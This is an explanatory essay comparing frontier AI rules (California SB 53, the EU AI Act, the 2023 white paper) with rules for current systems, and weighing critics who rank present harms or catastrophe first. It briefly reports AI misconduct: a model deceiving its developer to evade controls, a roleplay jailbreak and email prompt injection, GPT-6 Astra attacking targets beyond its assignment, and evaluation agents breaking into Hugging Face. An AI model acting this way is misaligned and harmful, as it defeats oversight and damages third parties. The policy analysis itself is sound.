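# Regulating frontier AI alongside rules for current AI systems

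## What frontier rules and rules for current AI systems cover

Much of the law on artificial intelligence (AI) falls into two groups. Frontier rules bind only the companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They address catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage from a single event. Rules for current systems cover harms from AI already in use, such as biased hiring tools, unsafe chatbots, fraud and deepfakes, regardless of the size of the underlying model. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is a frontier rule, while Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, whose duties begin in January 2027, covers current systems. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rules. A government's policy portfolio for AI consists of such laws, the agencies that enforce them and the budgets that fund the work.

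### Models, systems and uses

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as the trained parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, together with the architecture, which specifies how a computer applies those numbers to an input. A system adds an interface for entering text or data and receiving answers, and the configuration that joins the parts. That configuration can include standing instructions to the model, a database for it to search, and filters that block some requests or replies. A chatbot app is a system, and so is an applicant-screening product that runs on the same model. A use is what someone does with the system, such as an employer ranking four hundred applicants for one job.

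EU law makes the same distinction between models and systems. Under one of the AI Act's explanatory recitals (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*), a model is a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. On this view, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, do not need their own category. The European Commission advises that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as a system.

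The developer is the organisation that trains a model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts a system to use, such as the employer above. Often a vendor between them buys access to the model and builds a product on it. The Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, call such a company a downstream provider. Colorado's statute uses "developer" differently, for whoever makes or sells the decision tool, which will often be the vendor rather than the company that trained the model. One company can also hold several roles. When a developer puts its own model into its own chatbot, the duties for models continue to apply in addition to the duties for systems, according to the recitals.

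Courts and regulators have already had to decide whether a problem lies with an AI model or with the application built on it. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a Chinese court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held the developers responsible rather than the underlying model because parts of the system had elicited the material. Italy's data protection authority faced the opposite difficulty in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures to users, but the data may well have remained in the model, where changes to the service could not remove it. Sun and colleagues expect an unclear boundary between model and application to keep causing such problems, with duties falling on the wrong company, on two companies at once,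 or on no one.

### What frontier rules demand

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's statute in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the statute the first frontier safety legislation in the United States. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model by its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) and puts the heavier duties on developers with large revenues.

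A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, what it does if so, and how it protects the model's parameters from theft. It must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months. Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. All but one of the incidents on the statutory list involve actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this,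 in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Testing duties are firmer in Europe. The AI Act has a category for general-purpose models with systemic risk, its term for the large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Article 55, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires developers of these models to evaluate them by standardised methods, including adversarial testing, which tries to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks and report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor. The rules are weakest on outside audits. California asks large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess their models and to disclose how far those third parties took part, but does not require them to hire an auditor.

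Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, finds much the same pattern across jurisdictions. The feared harms are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, cyberattacks, mass persuasion, and loss of control over the AI. The tools are mostly transparency and reporting requirements, which apply to a few rich companies to spare everyone else the cost of compliance. California's law, for example, mainly requires developers to disclose information. They don't need a state licence to release a model, but they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

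### What rules for current systems demand

Rules for current AI systems vary because they target different harms. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025, including its frontier statute. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that some states are considering frontier bills while others are concentrating on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

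The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated decision technology that materially influences a decision about a person's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. The deployer must give notice that it uses such technology. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. The person can then have factual errors in their data corrected and ask for human review, which the deployer must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, and must look at the primary evidence and not simply default to the system's output. Whoever made or sold the technology must tell the deployer about its intended uses, its known limits and the categories of data behind it.

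Colorado's new AI law does not require bias checks. The 2024 statute it replaced came close, imposing a duty of care against discrimination and requiring impact assessments of high-risk systems. The new law dropped both but kept notices, explanations and rights of review, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Ordinary discrimination law still applies. The new law also sets out how a court divides fault between a tool's maker and its deployer in a discrimination suit, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

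Proposals for chatbots usually call for age protections, such as age checks and stricter settings for minors, and a duty to point users to help if they mention suicide. Proposals for synthetic media usually call for labels. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine and to disclose deepfakes. The Commission published guidelines on these duties in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

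### One model, three harms

Suppose a developer releases a single frontier model. A vendor builds a screening tool on it, and an employer's use of the tool marks down applicants who took time out of work to care for children. A fifteen-year-old talks every night to the developer's own chatbot, which runs on the same model, and the chatbot encourages her to harm herself. An attacker with an ordinary account uses the model to help write intrusion code and disables a hospital's network.

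| Harm | Who could have prevented it | Rule that would apply in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair ranking of job applicants | The employer, by checking the rankings; the vendor, by testing the tool for bias | Rules for current systems: automated decisions and discrimination |
| Encouragement of a teenager's self-harm | The company that runs the chatbot, by age protections and crisis responses; the developer, by training | Rules for current systems: chatbot safety and the protection of minors |
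| Disabled hospital network | The developer, by testing for attack skills, blocking requests and watching accounts; the hospital, by securing its network | Frontier rules, beside criminal law for the attacker |

Real statutes fit the table only loosely. In the hiring case, Colorado's law applies mainly to the employer and the vendor. A developer that supplied a component has no duties under the act if it did not actually know the component would end up in a decision tool. The act also excludes general chatbots, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends them for such decisions and that an acceptable-use policy forbids that use. A recruiter who pastes CVs into one probably cannot rely on this exclusion, because the recruiter intends the forbidden use. This reading is untested, as the act does not yet apply.

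In the teenager's case, the same company developed the model and operated the chatbot. As developer, it shaped how the model responds to a distressed user, and as operator, it chose the instructions and filters and decided whether to ask users their age. California's frontier statute would still not cover her case. It defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. Under that wording, even a hundred suicides in separate homes would not count as one incident.

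The hospital attack looks like the clearest case for frontier rules, because only the developer can test the model's attack skills before release, and whatever helps one attacker will help others. Yet AGORA's text of the California law covers a cyberattack only where the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and an attacker who directs the work supplies that oversight. The part of the definition on expert help to humans covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. So the attack may well fall outside the statute even if enough people die to meet its threshold. The EU's definition of a serious incident avoids this gap by including any death or serious harm to health that an AI system leads to, directly or indirectly, regardless of who was in charge.

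### Why "present" and "future" are poor names

Caputo comes close to treating rules for current AI systems as the law of present harms and frontier rules as the law of future risks. He describes frontier rules as a layer on top of sector laws against the bias, discrimination and exploitation "occurring today", and he notes that advocates of frontier rules admitted in 2025 that the harms they feared had not happened yet.

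The example shows one problem with the names "frontier" and "current", because the model that ranks the applicants and talks to the teenager is itself a frontier model, and the harm it does there is ordinary and immediate. Another problem is that the capabilities frontier rules tell developers to test for are no longer hypothetical. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety, though they pointed to early signs in chemistry. That judgement no longer holds for the models of late 2026, at least for cyberattacks. People can still disagree about how urgent the matter is, since a capability can arrive well before anyone does catastrophic damage with it. The dates of the laws do not fit the names either. California's law, which is supposed to address future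 risks, has applied since January 2026, while Colorado's law on everyday decisions does not start until a year later.

Frontier rules and rules for current systems differ in the severity of the losses they address and in whom they hold responsible. Frontier rules deal with very large losses from a single event, and they put duties on the developer because it is often the only party able to see the danger. When a company uses an unreleased model internally, for example, there is no downstream employer or vendor to regulate. Rules for current systems deal mostly with losses to one person at a time, and they usually hold responsible whoever chose to use the system in the setting where the loss occurred.

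Neither criterion separates the two sets of rules cleanly. A specialised drug-design system can propose lethal molecules without being a frontier model, and Anderljung and colleagues would leave such systems to more targeted law. California's legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks later and need further legislation. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights and public health, so a bias in one model that spread to thousands of employers' tools might count.

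### The question and the main positions

People still disagree about whether frontier rules should be a narrow part of a wider set of AI rules, and about how lawmakers can pursue them without neglecting people affected by current AI systems, such as job applicants and teenagers. There are five main positions.

- Supporters of narrow frontier rules, the 2023 paper among them, want special duties for the few developers whose models could cause a catastrophe, as one part of a portfolio that also deals urgently with the harms of current systems.
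- People who put present harms first argue that lawmakers have little time and money to spend on AI and owe it to those whom AI is already hurting.
- For those who put catastrophe first, a loss that nobody could reverse deserves priority even when its probability is uncertain.
- Advocates of regulating uses would place legal duties on what people do with AI and leave the model itself alone, since the same model can serve a hospital and the person attacking it.
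- A single framework appeals to those who see common causes behind all these harms, such as hasty release and weak accountability, and who would have one body of law cover the lot.

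## The case for narrow frontier rules beside other AI rules

The main early case for narrow frontier rules is the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, and disagreed on some points. In a summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, Anderljung and two co-authors acknowledged that employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had helped write a proposal for regulating those companies, and called readers' suspicion of bias "healthy".

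### Which models the proposal covers

The white paper defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception.

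The definition covers models that "could" have dangerous capabilities because developers would have to follow many of the proposed rules before anyone knows what a model can do. As a proxy, the authors suggest covering models that advance the state of the art, which regulators might identify by training compute. They count a capability as dangerous only if access to it significantly raises the risk of harm above what people could cause without the model.

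*Regulating the AI Frontier* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Anderljung and colleagues' definition of frontier AI would over time cover models far behind the best ones. Their definition is tied to the level of risk, whereas one tied to the state of the art would move as the field advances. Some of the group would have preferred to define the frontier by how new and broad a model's capabilities are.

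The authors leave narrow systems to other law partly because someone who builds a model to find the most toxic compounds or the most virulent pathogens intends the harm or at least foresees it, and so is much easier to hold liable. They think existing law should already cover such people, and that lawmakers should urgently amend it where it doesn't. The developer of a general-purpose model, by contrast, may create a danger without knowing it. A foundation model that someone could adapt into a narrow but severely dangerous tool still counts as frontier.

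### Why rules on uses would fall short

Many AI laws and bills of the time imposed duties in particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues consider these rules valuable but expect them to miss some of the most severe risks because of three problems, which they call unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation.

The unexpected capabilities problem is that a model's general performance tends to improve smoothly with more data and compute, while particular skills can appear suddenly. Language models have abruptly become able to do modular arithmetic, unscramble words and answer questions in Farsi. Users find further skills after release. Anderljung and colleagues noted in a January 2024 Lawfare article that researchers had wide access to OpenAI's GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered how much it helped to ask the model to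 think step by step. A rule for hospitals or power plants binds the users lawmakers can foresee, but not a member of the public who discovers an unexpected ability in an ordinary chatbot.

Critics have argued that the sudden emergence of skills is a "mirage" produced by all-or-nothing scoring, and that smoother measures would show gradual progress. Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, and that nobody knows in advance which smoother measure would predict them. The policy argument probably holds even if skills emerge gradually, as long as developers sometimes fail to find a skill before release, as happened with GPT-3.

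The deployment safety problem is that safeguards can fail. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. In April 2023, a user got ChatGPT to give instructions for making napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. An attacker can also hide commands in an email, and an AI assistant that reads the email may carry them out. Penalties for misuse have limited effect because criminals and hostile governments are the users least likely to obey the law. Supporters of frontier rules therefore want to place duties on the developer, who controls the safeguards.

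Part of this problem favours rules on uses. The authors concede that the harm a model does may depend almost entirely on context the developer can't see. A model can use the same copywriting skill for an internal memo or a propaganda campaign.

The proliferation problem starts with cost, because training a leading model took tens of millions of dollars in 2023 and running a finished one took far less. Many more people could therefore misuse such a model than could build one. Models also spread. Meta gave approved researchers the parameters of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. A study that Anderljung and colleagues cite in the Lawfare article found that removing the safety filters from one of Meta's openly released models cost less than $200. Once anyone can download a model, authorities have little hope of finding every user who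 breaks a rule. Thieves might also take a model before its developer releases it, when there are no outside users to regulate. This is one of the main reasons Anderljung and colleagues want duties to begin during development.

### Standards, visibility and compliance

The white paper sets out three building blocks for regulation. The first is a process for writing safety standards that would involve ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives. The second is visibility for regulators through disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection. The third is mechanisms to ensure compliance, with options of increasing severity: voluntary certification, a supervisory authority that can impose fines, and a government licence to deploy a frontier model or even to develop one.

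They consider licences justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and they thought that licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Licensing also tends to protect the companies that already have licences. One co-author, writing in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch*, expected that some form of licensing would be necessary but wanted competition rules alongside it. This co-author also proposed making developers liable for some harms even when they had met every licence condition, so that compliance would not become a "tick box" exercise.

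Under the proposed safety standards, the developer first assesses the model's risks by testing for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts then scrutinise the model. The results determine how the developer may release it. The table condenses an illustrative scheme for these release decisions by Anderljung and colleagues.

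| Assessed risk | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | No extra limits from frontier rules; other AI law still applies |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Limits on passing the model's parameters to high-risk parties; careful monitoring, for instance for 12 months |
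| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict pathogens that escape them | Identity checks on customers, banned applications, limits on further training, strict monitoring |
| Severe risks that safeguards can't reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release; protection against theft; possible deletion |

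After release, the developer would repeat a lighter assessment, perhaps every three months, because new tools and techniques can make an old model more capable. The authors consider these standards suitable for other foundation models too. They suggest reserving stricter practices, such as avoiding large jumps in capability between generations, for frontier models.

### The argument that the two sets of rules fit together

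Anderljung and colleagues say that frontier regulation should "only be one part of a broader policy portfolio" and that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems. Their summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI includes among these risks AI that makes critical decisions without assurance of fairness, accidents where AI enters safety-critical fields, and disinformation. The Lawfare article uses aviation as a model. American regulators approve a new aircraft before it flies, and separate rules cover who may fly it, how to maintain it, how passengers behave and where it may land.

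Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Some severe harms come from the general capabilities of a model, while others, such as an unfair ranking of job applicants, come from the use of a system in a particular setting.
2. Developers are best placed to find and contain dangerous capabilities, and vendors and deployers are best placed to check what a system does in their own setting.
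3. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so frontier rules cost everyone else little.
4. Regulators of housing, credit or medicine can stay with the fields they know while a specialist body oversees the developers.
5. Therefore lawmakers should adopt frontier rules as a narrow addition to rules for current systems.

The fourth premise draws most on Caputo. In his layered scheme, frontier rules give a reasonable guarantee against harms that only frontier models can cause, so sector regulators can concentrate on what they do best. He gives the example of the EU's AI Act, whose ordinary provisions also apply to a frontier model when someone uses it in critical infrastructure or in decisions about access to education.

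California produced an official study with a similar division of labour. Governor Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed the earlier frontier bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would publish information about their safety practices and the law would protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators. The report also argues that evidence-based policy can draw on modelling, adversarial testing and the history of other industries, and need not wait for harm.

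The California study is weaker support for the complementarity argument than it might seem. Bommasani and colleagues don't cover jobs, the environmental effects of data centres or the full range of misuse, because they took the governor's request to be about frontier models. They don't argue that separate laws for those problems work better, and they take no position on any bill. Their study is also not wholly independent of the 2023 proposal, since Markus Anderljung was one of the draft's reviewers.

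### Whether frontier models are dangerous enough

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues based their case for frontier rules on the view that it was prudent to assume the next generation of models could have the capabilities that existing ones seemed to lack. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) cited recent assessments which concluded that existing systems did not meaningfully increase biological risk, though they expected future systems to be more capable.

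By September 2026, the position had changed for cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level, the highest on the company's scale. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that in 29.2% of runs the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on simulated targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

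These tests bear on controllability as well as skill, because the model went beyond its task. They don't measure the danger from the product customers use, because the targets were simulated and the filters were off. OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Still, regulators now have fairly clear evidence that such capabilities exist and that safeguards are the only barrier to using them.

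The evidence on biological risk is less settled. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own product against its own threshold. It also concerns groups with money and expertise, so the 2023 worry about non-experts needs separate evidence.

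A July 2026 incident bears more directly on whether rules for uses leave a gap. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. No employer, vendor or customer had put the system to use. The damage was far from catastrophic, but it came from a developer's own testing, a stage when Anderljung and colleagues had said rules should already apply. Someone who prefers to regulate uses could answer that the evaluation was itself a use, with OpenAI as the user. This is partly persuasive, though a rule on that use would closely resemble a frontier rule.

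### Whether the harms, companies and regulators divide so neatly

Disinformation falls on both sides of the division of harms. The summary by Anderljung and colleagues names it as one of the other challenges facing governments, but also lists persuasive disinformation at scale among the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a single fake video is the responsibility of whoever makes or spreads it, while a developer also bears some responsibility for a model that can run a whole campaign on minimal instruction. But if the scale of a harm determines which rules cover it, regulators on each side may leave it to the other.

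The premise that few companies are at the frontier was easy to accept in 2024, when Schuett and colleagues named three frontier systems, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bommasani and colleagues' examples for March 2025 included models from eight companies, among them Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. The two lists use somewhat different definitions, so comparing them doesn't show how much the number grew, and eight is still a small number. Caputo thinks it could rise much further if progress comes to depend less on enormous training runs. Regulators currently seem to rely on a short list of known companies, and he doubts that this would work if there were many more.

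The risk-based definition adds to the difficulty. If a capability remains dangerous while models that have it become cheaper to build every year, either the rules reach more and smaller companies and stop being narrow, or lawmakers exempt models as dangerous as the ones that first worried them. Anderljung and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that society's defences may improve until an old capability no longer poses a severe risk. They also accept that if millions of people could build frontier models, governments might have to put more effort into regulating how the models are used and protecting against harmful uses. The case for narrow rules is therefore strongest while dangerous capabilities remain expensive to create.

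Sector regulators know their own fields, but a credit regulator, for example, may need facts about an AI system that only its developer has. In the California study, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that adverse event reporting, a system for collecting reports of harm after release, could help existing regulators deal with the risks it uncovers, often perhaps without new powers specific to AI. They also suggest that a review of those regulators' authority could show where new powers are necessary. Reporting would connect the two sets of rules, though it would not oblige regulators to act on the reports.

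### What would secure action on current systems

Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 proposal is much more detailed about frontier models than about current systems. They describe standards, powers to obtain information, penalties and possible licences for frontier models. They also call for urgent action on current systems, but don't say which legislature should act, by when or with what funding.

They do expect some indirect benefits. Governments that develop better ways to test AI could apply them in health care, finance and hiring, and acting early in a model's life may prevent later problems. These benefits are plausible but limited, since a test of whether a model can help design a pathogen won't show whether a hiring tool is biased. The authors accept that their proposal leaves many harms unaddressed, and they list its relation to other AI regulation among the details still to work out.

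A paper about one kind of law doesn't have to draft all the others, just as people who write standards for aircraft engines don't also have to secure refunds for delayed passengers. That defence is enough if the claim is only that frontier rules are worth having. The claim that they complement other AI rules is stronger, and it requires those other rules to exist. Caputo's layers fit a jurisdiction that already has working sector law, but one that lacks it could adopt the whole 2023 proposal without helping the rejected job applicant.

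The argument also requires that passing frontier rules not use up the time, money or political will needed for rules on current systems. The list above leaves out this premise. Anderljung and colleagues offer no evidence for it, and nothing in their proposal would make it true.

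## The cases for ranking the risks: present harms first, or catastrophe first

Supporters of complementary rules assume that lawmakers can deal with frontier models and current systems at the same time. Some critics doubt this, and others think one should take priority even if lawmakers can do both. The critics disagree about whether present harms or catastrophe should come first.

### Documented victims against conjecture

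In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 2,000 people signed it. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru and others. Within days, Gebru and her co-authors objected in a reply published by DAIR (2023), the research institute she founded. They named three ongoing harms that the letter left out: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called the risks described in the letter hypothetical.

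The argument for putting present harms first is partly that regulators can get better evidence about them. A regulator who investigates a biased hiring tool can interview the rejected applicants, examine the rankings and check a year later whether a new rule helped. There are no past cases of human extinction to study and no failure rate to measure, so it is hard to tell whether a rule to prevent it would work.

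The case for putting present harms first also rests on what lawmakers owe to particular people. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The DAIR statement mentions workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, immigrants who face automated border surveillance, and artists whose work companies have taken. On this view, lawmakers have an obligation to these people now, and the possibility of a larger loss later doesn't remove it.

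Putting present harms first still means regulating developers. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, wanted a law that would make companies disclose their training data and model architectures and hold them accountable for their products' outputs. Such a law would bind OpenAI as firmly as a frontier rule does, and it would also cover the makers of much smaller models.

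Critics still called the larger fears conjecture in 2025 and 2026. *AI's False Gods* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers. Of those who answered, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the threat from superintelligence a speculative hypothesis that a financial bubble has amplified. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reports that the linguist Emily Bender, also a Stochastic Parrots author, remains more concerned with immediate risks. Bender and Hanna's *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026) criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on the existential threat of AI.

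That podcast episode came out in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in had an identifiable victim and no human attacker. It also showed that a model well short of AGI can attack a network, so the survey is weaker support than it looks. The step from such incidents to an irreversible loss remains conjecture. The argument from evidence still supports ranking unfair hiring above human extinction, but it gives much less support for ranking unfair hiring above severe cyberattacks.

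### Scarce political attention

One argument for putting present harms first is that legislatures pass few AI laws in any year, and hearings and front-page coverage are limited too. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on the Stochastic Parrots paper called it dangerous to "distract ourselves" with an imagined utopia or apocalypse. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in Nature, took the same position.

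The AI Now Institute argues that focusing on AGI and existential risk distracts from present harms in two ways. If AGI is always months away, governments have an excuse to delay dealing with the AI systems their citizens already live with. And when the debate centers on existential risk, it narrows to whether to speed AI up or slow it down, which leaves little room for questions such as whether a hospital should buy a particular tool.

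Its directors, Kak and Myers West, also pointed to the United States Senate's nine closed "insight forums" on AI. They called the forums a stalling tactic that diverted the momentum for regulation into a process dominated by industry. Discussion did take the place of legislation, but the forums didn't produce a frontier statute either. They are better evidence that a slow process can delay every kind of AI rule than that one kind displaces another.

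AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes the point more mildly. The organisation takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence and AGI receive while highly capable models already need governing. This is close to the position of Anderljung and colleagues, except that AlgorithmWatch focuses its own work on present and near-future problems.

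Experiments and budgets give some evidence on whether attention to catastrophe comes at the expense of present harms. Congress still hears from the AI Now Institute. In June 2026 two of its representatives testified, one to the Senate Banking Committee and one to a House subcommittee on workforce protections, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

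### Who profits from the warnings

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator, or over the drafting of its rules, that the rules serve the industry. Critics of talk about AI catastrophe describe several ways this can happen.

Warning about catastrophe can help an AI company attract investors, because a company that says its product may soon outthink humanity is also telling the market that the product is powerful. The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of AGI keeps money flowing to the few companies able to train the largest models, and that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Bender said in January 2026 that by "AI", companies mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

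Governments can respond as investors do. According to the *Nature* editorial, the image of an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete for it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating AI companies. The AI Now Institute recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, a billion-dollar American programme that sought broad advances in AI. Hopes of military advantage and anxiety about Japan helped to motivate the programme, which failed to meet its own goals.

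Companies can also capture regulation through the text of a law. According to the AI Now Institute, SB 813, a bill before California's legislature in 2025, would have let developers certify their own models as safe and use the certificate to shield themselves from civil suits. If that is right, a law presented as a safety measure would have made it harder for a family suing over an injury to get a remedy.

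Companies' motive to exaggerate the risks doesn't show that the warnings are false, since makers of smoke alarms also gain from the fear of fire. Nor has every frontier bill suited the industry. A safety non-profit helped draft SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The AI Now Institute itself reports that members of Congress attacked the bill as bad for innovation and that the governor was under immense pressure. A bill that mainly served the leading developers would probably have met less opposition. It makes more sense to look for regulatory capture bill by bill, by asking whether each one adds duties for developers or removes their liability.

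Companies also have more direct ways to gain influence than warning of catastrophe. *AI's economic reckoning* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, saying Democrats "cannot let the AI money silence us". He was apparently referring to pro-industry super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections.

Hashim argues in *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes policies that are timid compared with the danger he describes. Hashim thinks this mismatch makes it too easy to dismiss Amodei as another executive trying to shape regulation in his own favour, and that dismissing him could be fatal if he is right.

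### Who decides what counts as safety

Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues for rejecting the term "frontier AI" because of the harm it does. The term's history helps explain why critics care. Nerlich (2023), who traced the phrase, quotes an AI risk researcher who found its first proper definition in the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. So the people who proposed frontier rules, some of them company employees, also supplied the vocabulary others use to discuss those rules. The word flatters the companies, since a frontier suggests new territory and people bold enough to enter it.

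The meaning of "safety" is also disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reports no consensus on which research counts as AI safety, although the field's leaders have growing influence with policymakers. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts SB 1047, where safety mainly meant preventing mass casualties or very large financial damage, with a sociotechnical approach that also considers how a system behaves among the people and institutions around it. Under AlgoSoc's engineering test, software becomes unsafe when it is too complex for anyone to sign off on its quality. A hiring tool that nobody understands would fail this test, and a frontier model might too.

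The choice of meaning decides whether a case like that of the teenager and the chatbot reaches a safety agency at all.

Which risks come first also determines whose knowledge counts. The AI Now Institute points to nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI in patient care, and to parents who fight facial recognition in classrooms. It argues that talk of AGI turns technologists into authorities on fields they have never worked in. *Nature* was concerned that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominates the conversation. The Stochastic Parrots team made the same complaint about academics, many of whom it considered financially dependent on Silicon Valley.

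This may be the most durable argument for putting present harms first, because it would hold even if the catastrophic risks were large. A nurse would still know things about patients that an AI researcher doesn't. But it shows only who should take part in ranking the risks, and nurses might well decide that engineered pathogens come first.

### Why some put catastrophe first

Lawmakers usually learn from their mistakes and revise the law. Colorado passed a law on automated decisions in 2024, replaced it two years later, and can amend the new version if it fails. People who put catastrophe first argue that if humans lost control of AI systems more capable than themselves, lawmakers would have no chance to revise the rules. They conclude that preventing this loss of control needs more effort in advance than problems where lawmakers can try again.

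The argument from scale is that a catastrophe would harm everyone alive and everyone who might live later. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long studied the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. In comments included in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90%. If engineers disagreed that way about a bridge, he argues, it would close immediately, before anyone learned which group was right.

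The comparison is persuasive about what to do when even the optimists' figure is intolerable, but weaker on where the figures come from. Engineers can inspect a bridge and know how often similar ones have failed, whereas estimates of extinction risk are personal judgements. Soares's ranges also leave out people like Bender, who don't accept the premise. Closing a bridge means a detour for commuters, while halting AI would mean giving up or delaying whatever good it might do.

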